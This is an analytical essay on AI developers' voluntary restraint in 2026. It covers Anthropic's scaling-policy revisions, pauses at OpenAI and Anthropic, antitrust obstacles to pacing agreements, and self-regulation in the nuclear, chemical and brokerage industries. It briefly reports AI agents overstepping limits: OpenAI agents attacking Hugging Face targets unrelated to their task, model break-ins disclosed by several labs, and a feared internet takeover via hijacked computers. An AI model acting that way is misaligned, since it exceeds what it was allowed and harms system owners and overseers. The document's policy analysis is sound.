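Anthropic had made a similar promise on its own before the Seoul summit. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy for managing catastrophic risks. When it updated the policy in October 2024, it said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, according to the text quoted in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic would have to stop unless the safeguards for that level were ready. Anthropic itself decided whether they were ready, and it could rewrite the policy.

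Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

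Anthropic's reasoning resembles Hobbes's second premise, that whoever keeps an agreement first takes a risk. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic adds that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This may be true, but it was just as true in 2023, and the difference by 2026 was that Anthropic had more to lose.

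The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the revision kept all the protections Anthropic already had, and added regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a list of non-binding safety goals. Some of the stronger security measures became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's protections if they were more effective and it could introduce them at a similar cost. This modest pledge could stop Anthropic from falling behind the safest of its rivals, but it would not make Anthropic pause unless a rival paused first, and perhaps not even then.

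Supporters and critics of the change disagree about what Anthropic had promised. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the revision in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had almost always described the policy to them as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says Anthropic abandoned many promises, including one not to proceed when it would be dangerous, and notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made them.

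Both sides may be right. The promise had a condition, but many people heard it as unconditional. That made it less useful, because a developer that vows to pause regardless of what its rivals do gives them no reason to pause too; they benefit from its restraint either way. Under a well-publicised promise to pause if three named rivals did the same, those rivals would at least have had to pause to get that benefit.

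The revision is also in some tension with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it could not reduce enough. But the Seoul text allows a company to change its approach if it publishes its reasons, as Anthropic did. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy.

### The calls to slow down

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for government help but promised nothing themselves, although some were in a position to slow their own companies. The signatories included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI chief research officer Mark Chen, and senior figures at Google and Meta. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, explained in a comment why they might not slow down alone: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

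Pachocki was more hopeful by September. He called for "extreme caution" and said he expected AI labs to slow down voluntarily (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*, 2026).

Amodei published his three-step plan on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was his alarm at the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had gone after targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thought every frontier developer should act as if the attack had been its own failure.

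Only the first step of the plan, admitting embedded evaluators, placed an immediate duty on anyone, and Anthropic accepted that duty alone. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said some of this would need government support for legal reasons. The third step is international coordination.

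The replies were warm, but only Altman made a new commitment, matching the pledge on evaluators. Musk's endorsement and Hassabis's earlier support for a general pause did not bind their companies to anything.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at a "real competitive cost". On 28 September it also halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns about the model's unauthorised behaviour.

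These decisions came after a summer in which several AI companies disclosed break-ins by their models. KTVU lists disclosures by OpenAI on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Google's three dated from May, and the company disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked. Google may have told officials or rivals privately before then. The 2023 commitment to "work toward" sharing such information set no deadline, so it is hard to call the delay a breach.

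After so much bad publicity, continuing at full speed had become riskier for a company's reputation and its relations with the government, so a pause then is weaker evidence of self-restraint than a pause in a quiet year.

Anthropic's delay, announced by Amodei on 30 November, is better evidence in this respect because no incident prompted it. The company postponed pre-training by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

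Besides delaying its next model, Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had already moved dozens of others. It had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Moving the staff suggests that Anthropic wanted to do more than look careful, since it could have announced a delay without reassigning its best engineers.

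It is hard to tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to an Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Other news may have contributed, but investors did not panic. Better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property from theft. But six weeks could matter a great deal if a rival used them to overtake the company.

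The delay is also small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that rate lasted for a year, but all progress stopped for six weeks of it, Anthropic would still advance about 1.8 times as far as in a year at the old speed. The actual figure would be higher, because much of its research continues during the delay.

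### OpenAI's proposal for limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published their proposal on OpenAI's website for limits on superintelligence. NDTV Profit reports that it includes two principles for industry-wide standards. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further. The first threshold would focus on whether people could still monitor what a model was doing.

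In 2023 Altman and Brockman were far more doubtful about holding back from building superintelligence. With Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, they wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping its creation would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. Now they say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

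To set the thresholds, OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. If it gave the correct pieces probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gave two correct pieces probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of (1/16)^(−1/2), or 4. On average, it would be as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity.

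Unlike a compute cap, the measure would register a better algorithm that used no more operations. But developers could not compare their numbers directly, because their models may divide text differently. One company's model might process a long word as one piece and another's as two. If both gave the whole word a probability of 1/16, the first would have a perplexity of 16 on that word and the second 4, though neither predicted it better. Averaging over characters could correct for this, but developers would also have to use the same test passages and keep them out of the training data.

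Pachocki has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI has promised to publish its figures over time, although they are commercially sensitive. Outsiders cannot check the figures because OpenAI calculates them with internal code.

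Diario TI also notes that OpenAI does not propose a level for the first limit, name anyone to verify it, or specify what would happen to a company that exceeded it. The proposal gives governments no particular role. Since the limits are meant to rise, the developers would also need a rule for when to raise them, and those closest to the current limit would have the strongest reason to argue for an increase.

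### Restraint alone, in response and by agreement

A developer can hold back whatever its rivals do, which is unilateral restraint. It can hold back because a rival has done so, and stop if the rival stops, which is matched restraint. Or several developers can agree on the same limit and owe it to one another. The main steps of late 2026 were these:

| Step | Developer | Did it depend on a rival? |
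|---|---|---|
| Admitting embedded evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Anthropic's pledge did not; OpenAI's matched it |
| Pausing training and evaluation in September | OpenAI | No |
| Halting the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | No |
| Waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research | Anthropic | No |
| Delaying pre-training by at least six weeks | Anthropic | No |

Almost all the restraint was unilateral. The clearest case of one company matching another concerned access for evaluators, which may help build trust between developers later but does not limit compute or release. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work within a few months of each other, but neither made its pause depend on the other's. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards, which suggests it was not matching a rival's restraint.

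By December 2026 the frontier developers had announced no joint agreement to limit compute or delay releases. The Seoul commitments came closest because every signatory made the same promise, but each set its own threshold. The White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors but does not set a common pace.

The record therefore cannot show whether developers would keep an agreed limit when a rival was about to overtake them. But some have held back for weeks without an enforcer, which a single round of the prisoner's dilemma would not predict. Perhaps these companies think the danger to themselves is high enough to justify a short delay, or care about more than profit. They may also lose less by waiting a few weeks than the 2 points that separate holding back from racing in that game.

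### Why companies hold back

One explanation is the race to the top, in which recruits who favour responsible practices push other companies to adopt them. Amodei adds that customers and the press sometimes have the same effect, and that other companies can copy published safety techniques.

Some of the record supports Amodei's belief that good practices spread readily between companies. Eight months after Anthropic published the first version of its scaling policy, 16 companies promised to write frameworks with thresholds of their own. OpenAI matched the pledge on evaluators within a day. But OpenAI's narrower terms for its evaluators suggest that a practice can lose much of its substance as it spreads. Schaffelder and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 54 percent on their criteria, three times the median and well above Anthropic's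 34. If good practices spread as readily as Amodei believes, the companies should have copied more of them from one another by then.

Anthropic's promise to pause, the most demanding practice, did not spread at all. A race to the top should have led competitors to follow Anthropic's example, but they did not, and after more than two years the company dropped the promise for that reason. The race to the top seems to work for practices that help a company recruit or reassure customers, and to weaken when a practice would require the company to stop building its next product.

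Mowshowitz has a smaller doubt about the reasons recruits give for choosing Anthropic. Applicants know what the company likes to hear, so they may cite a safety practice even if pay or prestige mattered more. Other companies would then overestimate how much the practice helps with hiring. He thinks the effects are usually good, but a company that later discovered the mistake might lose interest in the practice.

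A second explanation is commercial self-interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei's concern is probably genuine but comes second to his ambitions. Karpf wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, every step of the plan would benefit Anthropic, and the company would revise any step that got in its way. The February revision gives him some support.

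A company in the lead has less to lose from a general slowdown, since its rivals would have to slow down too. But this fits Amodei's proposals, which would apply to every company, better than it fits the delay, which gave rivals time to catch up. Concern for safety and commercial interest are also hard to tell apart when they lead to the same decision. Someone who believed that a lone pause would let careless companies take the lead would have dropped the promise to pause, and so would someone who cared only about market share. A delay that continued while a rival took Anthropic's customers would be much better evidence of motive than anything so far.

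Karpf's main objection is that even well-meaning companies should not shape the system that regulates them. Bank supervisors can do their work because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines, but an evaluator without that backing may end up serving the company it reviews. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm.

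Karpf's criticism of Amodei is now partly out of date. Karpf wrote that Amodei wanted the public to trust the industry to regulate itself, but in November Amodei called for a law that would let officials block dangerous models. Karpf could still reply that such a law would make Anthropic's own practices the standard for everyone else. His objection applies more directly to OpenAI's November proposal, under which the developers would agree on the limits among themselves and measure their models with a test that OpenAI chose.

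## Whether competition law lets developers agree to slow down

In the game with two developers, both did better when both held back. Two petrol stations that agreed not to cut prices could have the same payoffs, but their customers would lose. Competition law, known in the United States as antitrust law, is designed to stop sellers from escaping their dilemma this way. Agreements among rivals to produce less, or later, are similarly suspect under this law, because buyers usually end up paying more or getting something worse.

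Frontier developers that agreed to a limit could therefore be sued for keeping to it. In the earlier game, each developer gained 2 when both kept to the limit instead of racing. If each expected to lose more than 2 in lawsuits over the agreement, both would do better to race, even if they trusted each other completely. Governments let Ostrom's long-lasting groups make their own rules, but American developers can't yet count on that.

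### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court has long applied the law only to unreasonable restraints. Holland & Knight describes two ways judges decide what is unreasonable.

Judges condemn some agreements *per se*, meaning without examining their effects. These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up markets, or restrict output when the restriction serves no wider joint project. Good motives do not save such agreements. In 1990 the Supreme Court condemned a boycott by Washington lawyers who represented poor defendants and wanted higher fees, even though better pay might have improved their clients' defence.

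Judges weigh other agreements case by case under the rule of reason. They ask what the restriction does, why the companies adopted it and whether its benefits to competition outweigh its harm. Holland & Knight expects the choice between the two approaches to decide a case about a pacing agreement.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the defence assumed that competition was unreasonable. Developers who said that racing makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling arguably bars agencies from weighing safety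 against lost competition, and fears that accepting one such benefit would lead to accepting many others.

### Sharing findings, testing and slowing down

A developer that discovers a way to make chatbots help with a biological weapon can probably warn its rivals lawfully. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust agencies, said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* recommends that statement as a model for AI. But the statement covered threats and defences, not output, costs or business plans. If the developer also told its rivals that the repair would delay its next model until March, that information could affect their own release dates.

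A shared test is riskier, although the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety testing lawful under the rule of reason, according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026). Companies that design a test can use it against competitors. As AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out, a company that helps set a safety threshold has some influence over when a rival's model reaches the market. If the test cost $50 million per model, for instance, a large developer might pay it easily while a small one gave up. The legal risk would be lower if each developer decided alone what to do with a model that failed, but then any of them could release it anyway.

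An agreement to cap compute or delay releases comes closest to the conduct that judges condemn outright. Vinson & Elkins calls the rule of reason a fragile basis for defending a pact to slow innovation. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the developers made things worse by presenting the slowdown as their goal. He says in Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* that they could have emphasised joint work on safety procedures and presented later releases only as a consequence.

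That advice relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, under which companies may restrict competition if a legitimate joint project reasonably requires it. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the doctrine protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe, and that such agreements increase output. Suppose racing would produce 100 units of output but carry a 20 percent chance of an accident that shut down the industry before it produced anything. Expected output would be 80. If a limit reduced output to 90 and the chance of an accident to 5 percent, expected output would be 85.5. But a judge who applied the *per se* rule would never make this calculation, and any judge who did make it would need risk estimates that nobody can reliably supply.

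A limit is harder to defend under competition law if rivals can check one another's compliance. Developers trust a cap more if they can see one another's training records, but those records reveal plans that competitors are supposed to keep to themselves. An evaluator who published only whether each developer had complied would reduce this problem, though the cap itself would still restrict output.

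### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his plan, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google in federal court in San Francisco. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development and that this would reduce the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They trace the alleged coordination to the July statement by employees of frontier developers.

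The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous, but they object to the companies agreeing privately to slow down. In a passage quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

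The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to split off from the other defendants and take its dispute to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The dispute over separation did not concern whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

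### Whether an endorsement is an agreement

The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. A shared understanding between competitors can break the law even if they sign nothing. The plaintiffs may also find evidence in private conversations. Business Today reported that the companies had been in talks and were working on an industry standards body.

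The companies can answer that the replies contained nothing to agree on, since nobody named a cap, a starting date or a penalty. Amodei had written that some of the coordination he wanted would need government support, which suggests he wasn't inviting his rivals to start immediately. The later pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were also separate decisions.

Two recent cases about hotel prices show what judges look for. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind the San Francisco court, upheld the dismissal of a suit against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software. Mondaq's *Antitrust And AI* explains that the software relied largely on public data and that the hotels did not have to follow its recommendations. In July 2026 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, revived a similar suit against Atlantic City casino hotels. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition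 Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that the hotels supplied private data, knew that their rivals did too, and set prices in ways that made little sense for a hotel acting alone.

By these standards, public praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement. A conditional pledge would be much stronger evidence, because a developer that promises to stop if its rivals stop has put the exchange in writing. This is a problem for pacing, because conditional pledges help solve the problem of who goes first, but the legally safest course is to slow down regardless of what rivals do.

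The subscribers must also show that the alleged agreement harmed them. A federal judge recently dismissed claims that Google's default search deals had held back innovation, Legal 500 reports, because the plaintiffs had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. The AI subscribers would have to show that better models would have gone on sale without the agreement. OpenAI says it stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own safety tests, so that model may not be a good example.

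### Ways to get permission

| Route | Government lawsuits | Private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Guarantees the rule of reason for joint research | Same guarantee; can also limit damages |
| Agency guidance or a letter about a specific plan | Makes a federal case unlikely | Does not prevent them, though judges may find it persuasive |
| Waiver issued by an agency without a new law | Works like guidance | Does not prevent them |
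| Exemption passed by Congress | Prevents them, within its terms | Prevents them, within its terms |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984, limits the damages that competitors can owe over joint research. Antitrust plaintiffs can normally collect three times their losses, but they can collect only their actual losses if the companies had notified the antitrust agencies of a joint project that the Act covers. A shared laboratory for studying AI safety could qualify. But the Act generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict what members sell or what other research they do, so a cap on each member's own training runs almost certainly would not qualify.

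The Biden administration withdrew the agencies' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000, in December 2024. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Developers can still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed plan. Stanley Woodward, who leads the department's antitrust division, said in September that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting".

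A letter approving a 60-day wait, for example, would be useful but could not stop subscribers from suing. An agency cannot create an exemption that Congress has not passed, as Mondaq points out, so a waiver that protected developers from everyone would require legislation.

American permission would not make an agreement to slow down legal in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and specifically mentions those that limit production, technical development or investment. It makes an exception for agreements that bring technical or economic progress and share the benefits fairly with consumers, if they restrict no more than necessary and leave enough competition. Developers could try to use this exception, but European regulators have punished companies for holding back a socially useful technology. Clubic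 reports that carmakers working together to reduce emissions paid about $1 billion in fines because they also agreed not to do better than the law required. A common AI safety standard could create a similar legal risk if it discouraged developers from exceeding it.

### Whether developers have to wait

Amodei wrote in September that the government should mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them. He said it would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety but would not have to take part in the talks. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption". Business Today reported that Chris Lehane of OpenAI also thought the companies could cooperate on safety without a waiver.

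Former enforcers largely side with OpenAI on ordinary safety work. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under Biden, says legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. A Vinson & Elkins lawyer in Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also sees more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

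Much of the disagreement probably comes from using "safety" for different activities. OpenAI can share information about attacks without waiting, and Amodei can still be right that a common speed limit needs government support. But OpenAI has since proposed industry-wide limits on the capability of superintelligence. If several developers agreed to those limits, they would be restricting what they could build, and Altman's assurance that they need not wait would be much less convincing.

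### The cartel objection

Critics of an exemption suspect that the leading companies want protection from competition. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for building a cartel. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that some smaller technology companies also feared an exemption would strengthen the largest ones.

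A cap on training could save the leading developers billions of dollars in computing costs while they charged customers the same prices, and it could keep a rival from overtaking them. Developers would have these incentives even if their concern about safety were sincere. The companies' requests may be broader than Amodei's essay suggested. On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

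A government could make an exemption from competition law much less useful to a cartel. It could forbid any discussion of prices or customers, let new companies join on equal terms, and make the exemption expire unless officials renewed it. It could also require evidence that each limit reduced a specific danger. Companies interested only in profit would then find the exemption less attractive, although the leading companies would still have a commercial advantage.

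Most of the experts on the Chamber's panel opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One thought Congress might write rules that the technology would soon make obsolete, whereas agencies can change guidance more easily. That flexibility also puts developers at risk, because a new administration could withdraw the guidance while they were still slowing down.

### Depending on the authority

Each developer can slow down on its own without permission, and developers can probably share warnings and run joint tests under existing law. They most need permission to agree on limits to training and release, which might stop a race. Only Congress can reliably protect them from private lawsuits over such agreements. A private body that set the pace of AI development would therefore depend on the central authority its members might have hoped to avoid.

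The US government has shown little willingness to grant this permission. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would support an exemption for such powerful companies. On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls with several of the companies, including all four that the subscribers had sued 11 days earlier, but the accord gave the companies no immunity.

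A legislature willing to permit a joint limit could also impose one. A company that obeyed a legal cap would not need an agreement with its rivals, and the plaintiffs in San Francisco do not object to companies asking for such a law. Legislators might still prefer to let developers write the details under an agency's supervision, because the developers know more about the technology. In return, legislators could demand inspections, public reports or stricter limits. Developers would find it hard to refuse if their alternative was an agreement that any subscriber could challenge in court.

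## Self-regulation with a government behind it

If the government can step in when self-governance fails, firms have a reason to care how their rivals behave, because one firm's breach could bring regulation on all of them.

Suppose five developers have agreed to a limit, and any one of them could gain 2 by breaking it. A breach has a 30 percent chance of becoming public. If it does, there is a 50 percent chance that the government responds with regulation that costs every developer 10. A developer that breaks the limit expects to lose 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5, which is less than the 2 it would gain, so the threat of regulation doesn't deter it. But the other four also expect to lose 1.5 each, or 6 in total, so they would benefit from spending anything less than 6 on inspectors and penalties that prevented the breach. If the chance of a government response were only 5 percent, the four would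 expect to lose 0.6 in total and would have little reason to pay for enforcement.

Firms must also believe that the government will hold back if they police each other well. If they expect strict regulation regardless, they gain nothing by doing so. Three American industries show how much the results depend on the details.

### Nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and enforce its own safety standards, and by the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that INPO has no government supervisor and that the industry created it after direct regulation and insurance had both failed to prevent the accident. The title of Joseph Rees's study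 of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the executives' belief that an accident at the worst plant could shut down all the others.

Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team of experienced nuclear staff, some on loan from other utilities, to inspect each plant. They spend about two weeks watching the operators work and comparing what they see with best practice elsewhere. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak openly. But at a yearly meeting it tells the chief executives of all the utilities how the plants compare, so an executive with a bad rating has to face the people whose businesses his plant endangers.

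Insurance adds to the pressure. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which considers INPO's findings when it sets premiums and requires its customers to belong to INPO. A utility that left INPO would therefore have serious trouble keeping the insurance that federal rules require for its plants. Federal law also makes all reactor owners help compensate the victims of a large accident at any plant, and each could owe more than $100 million per reactor.

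Even so, peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant that Philadelphia Electric ran in Pennsylvania, for years, but the company acted only after the plant was closed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the shutdown in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told Philadelphia Electric's directors that senior managers were to blame, and the company's chairman and president both left soon afterwards.

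Safety improved greatly in INPO's first three decades. Its president, James Ellis, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and had none by 2010. A reactor shuts down automatically when its instruments detect a dangerous condition. Over the same period, a typical plant's output rose from 63 percent of its maximum to more than 91 percent.

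INPO wasn't solely responsible for the improvements, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The improvements were also profitable. If a reactor produces 1,000 megawatts and its owner sells the electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour, each day of unplanned shutdown costs $960,000 in sales. INPO therefore usually pushed companies towards changes that would eventually earn them money, whereas AI developers would have to give up money under a limit on training.

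INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had recognised the danger in time.

### Chemical companies

The American chemical industry also organised itself after a disaster. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. A few years later the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that required all its members to commit to codes on matters such as preventing pollution and operating plants safely. But companies assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel members that fell short, although it had the power to.

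Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, with records from 1987 to 1996 on more than 3,000 plants. The plants belonged to about 1,500 American companies, a small minority of which took part in the programme. The companies had to report their toxic emissions to the federal government. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size and industry.

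This comparison matters because emissions were falling across the industry. If members cut theirs from 120 to 100 while similar non-members went from 100 to 70, the members could truthfully advertise a reduction even though they had fallen further behind. King and Lenox found that companies that joined Responsible Care polluted more for their size and line of business than those that stayed out, and then improved more slowly. The programme may have attracted companies that wanted a better reputation without having to earn it.

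*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) supports this finding over a longer period, 1988 to 2001. It estimates that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a separate study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that taking part reduced accidents. Companies apparently used the programme to deal with the risks that hurt them most, since an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

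In the early 2000s the association began to require members to hire outside auditors, who checked their headquarters and a sample of their plants. This corrected one of the programme's worst weaknesses. But the auditors certified each company's system for managing safety and pollution, and a company with a well-documented system can still pollute heavily. The data in these studies end before certification took effect, so they can't show whether it worked.

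### Brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has much stronger powers than INPO. A brokerage firm must join it to operate in the United States. It has more than 3,000 member firms and an annual budget of $1.3 billion from industry fees, almost as large as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas explains that FINRA can inspect its members, fine them, make them repay customers, suspend them or ban them from the business for life. A member can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

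FINRA writes its own rules, but the SEC must approve major changes, usually after a few months of public comment. Minor changes take effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. The SEC also requires most of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry, and it can punish a broker itself if FINRA does not.

Strong powers did not prevent a scandal at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. In the early 1990s share prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar. Dealers on the Nasdaq market made money by selling shares for slightly more than they paid, a difference called the spread. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd number of eighths. This kept the spread at a quarter of a dollar or more, so a dealer made at least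 $250 on 1,000 shares bought and sold, instead of $125 at the smallest possible spread.

An SEC investigation found in 1996 that dealers had pressured colleagues who offered customers better prices, and that the association had done far too little to stop them. Like nuclear executives, these dealers policed one another, but they did it to protect their profits at their customers' expense. The SEC made the association spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement and required more varied boards, with seats for members of the public.

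A government regulator can fail along with the self-regulatory body it oversees. Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm belonged to FINRA while he carried out an enormous fraud in his investment business, which FINRA did not examine. The SEC had authority over that business, but its inspector general later found that it had received six substantial complaints about Madoff over 16 years and had never investigated them competently.

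### What made the difference

| | Nuclear plants | Chemical companies, before certification | Brokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects? | Industry teams, with staff from other plants | The company itself | FINRA's examiners |
| Can the body expel a member? | Yes, which would put its insurance at risk | Yes, but it did not | Yes, which ends its business |
| Can it fine a member? | No, though a bad inspection can raise its premiums | No | Yes |
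| Can it stop dangerous activity? | No, but the NRC can close a plant | No | Yes, by suspending the member |
| Is the government threat credible? | Yes, as Peach Bottom showed | Weak, since breaking the codes was not illegal | Yes, as the 1996 case showed |

Federal regulators oversaw all three industries, so having a regulator was not enough. The Environmental Protection Agency could punish a chemical company for breaking pollution laws, but ignoring Responsible Care did not make a government penalty more likely. By contrast, the NRC could shut a nuclear plant for the same failings INPO had criticised.

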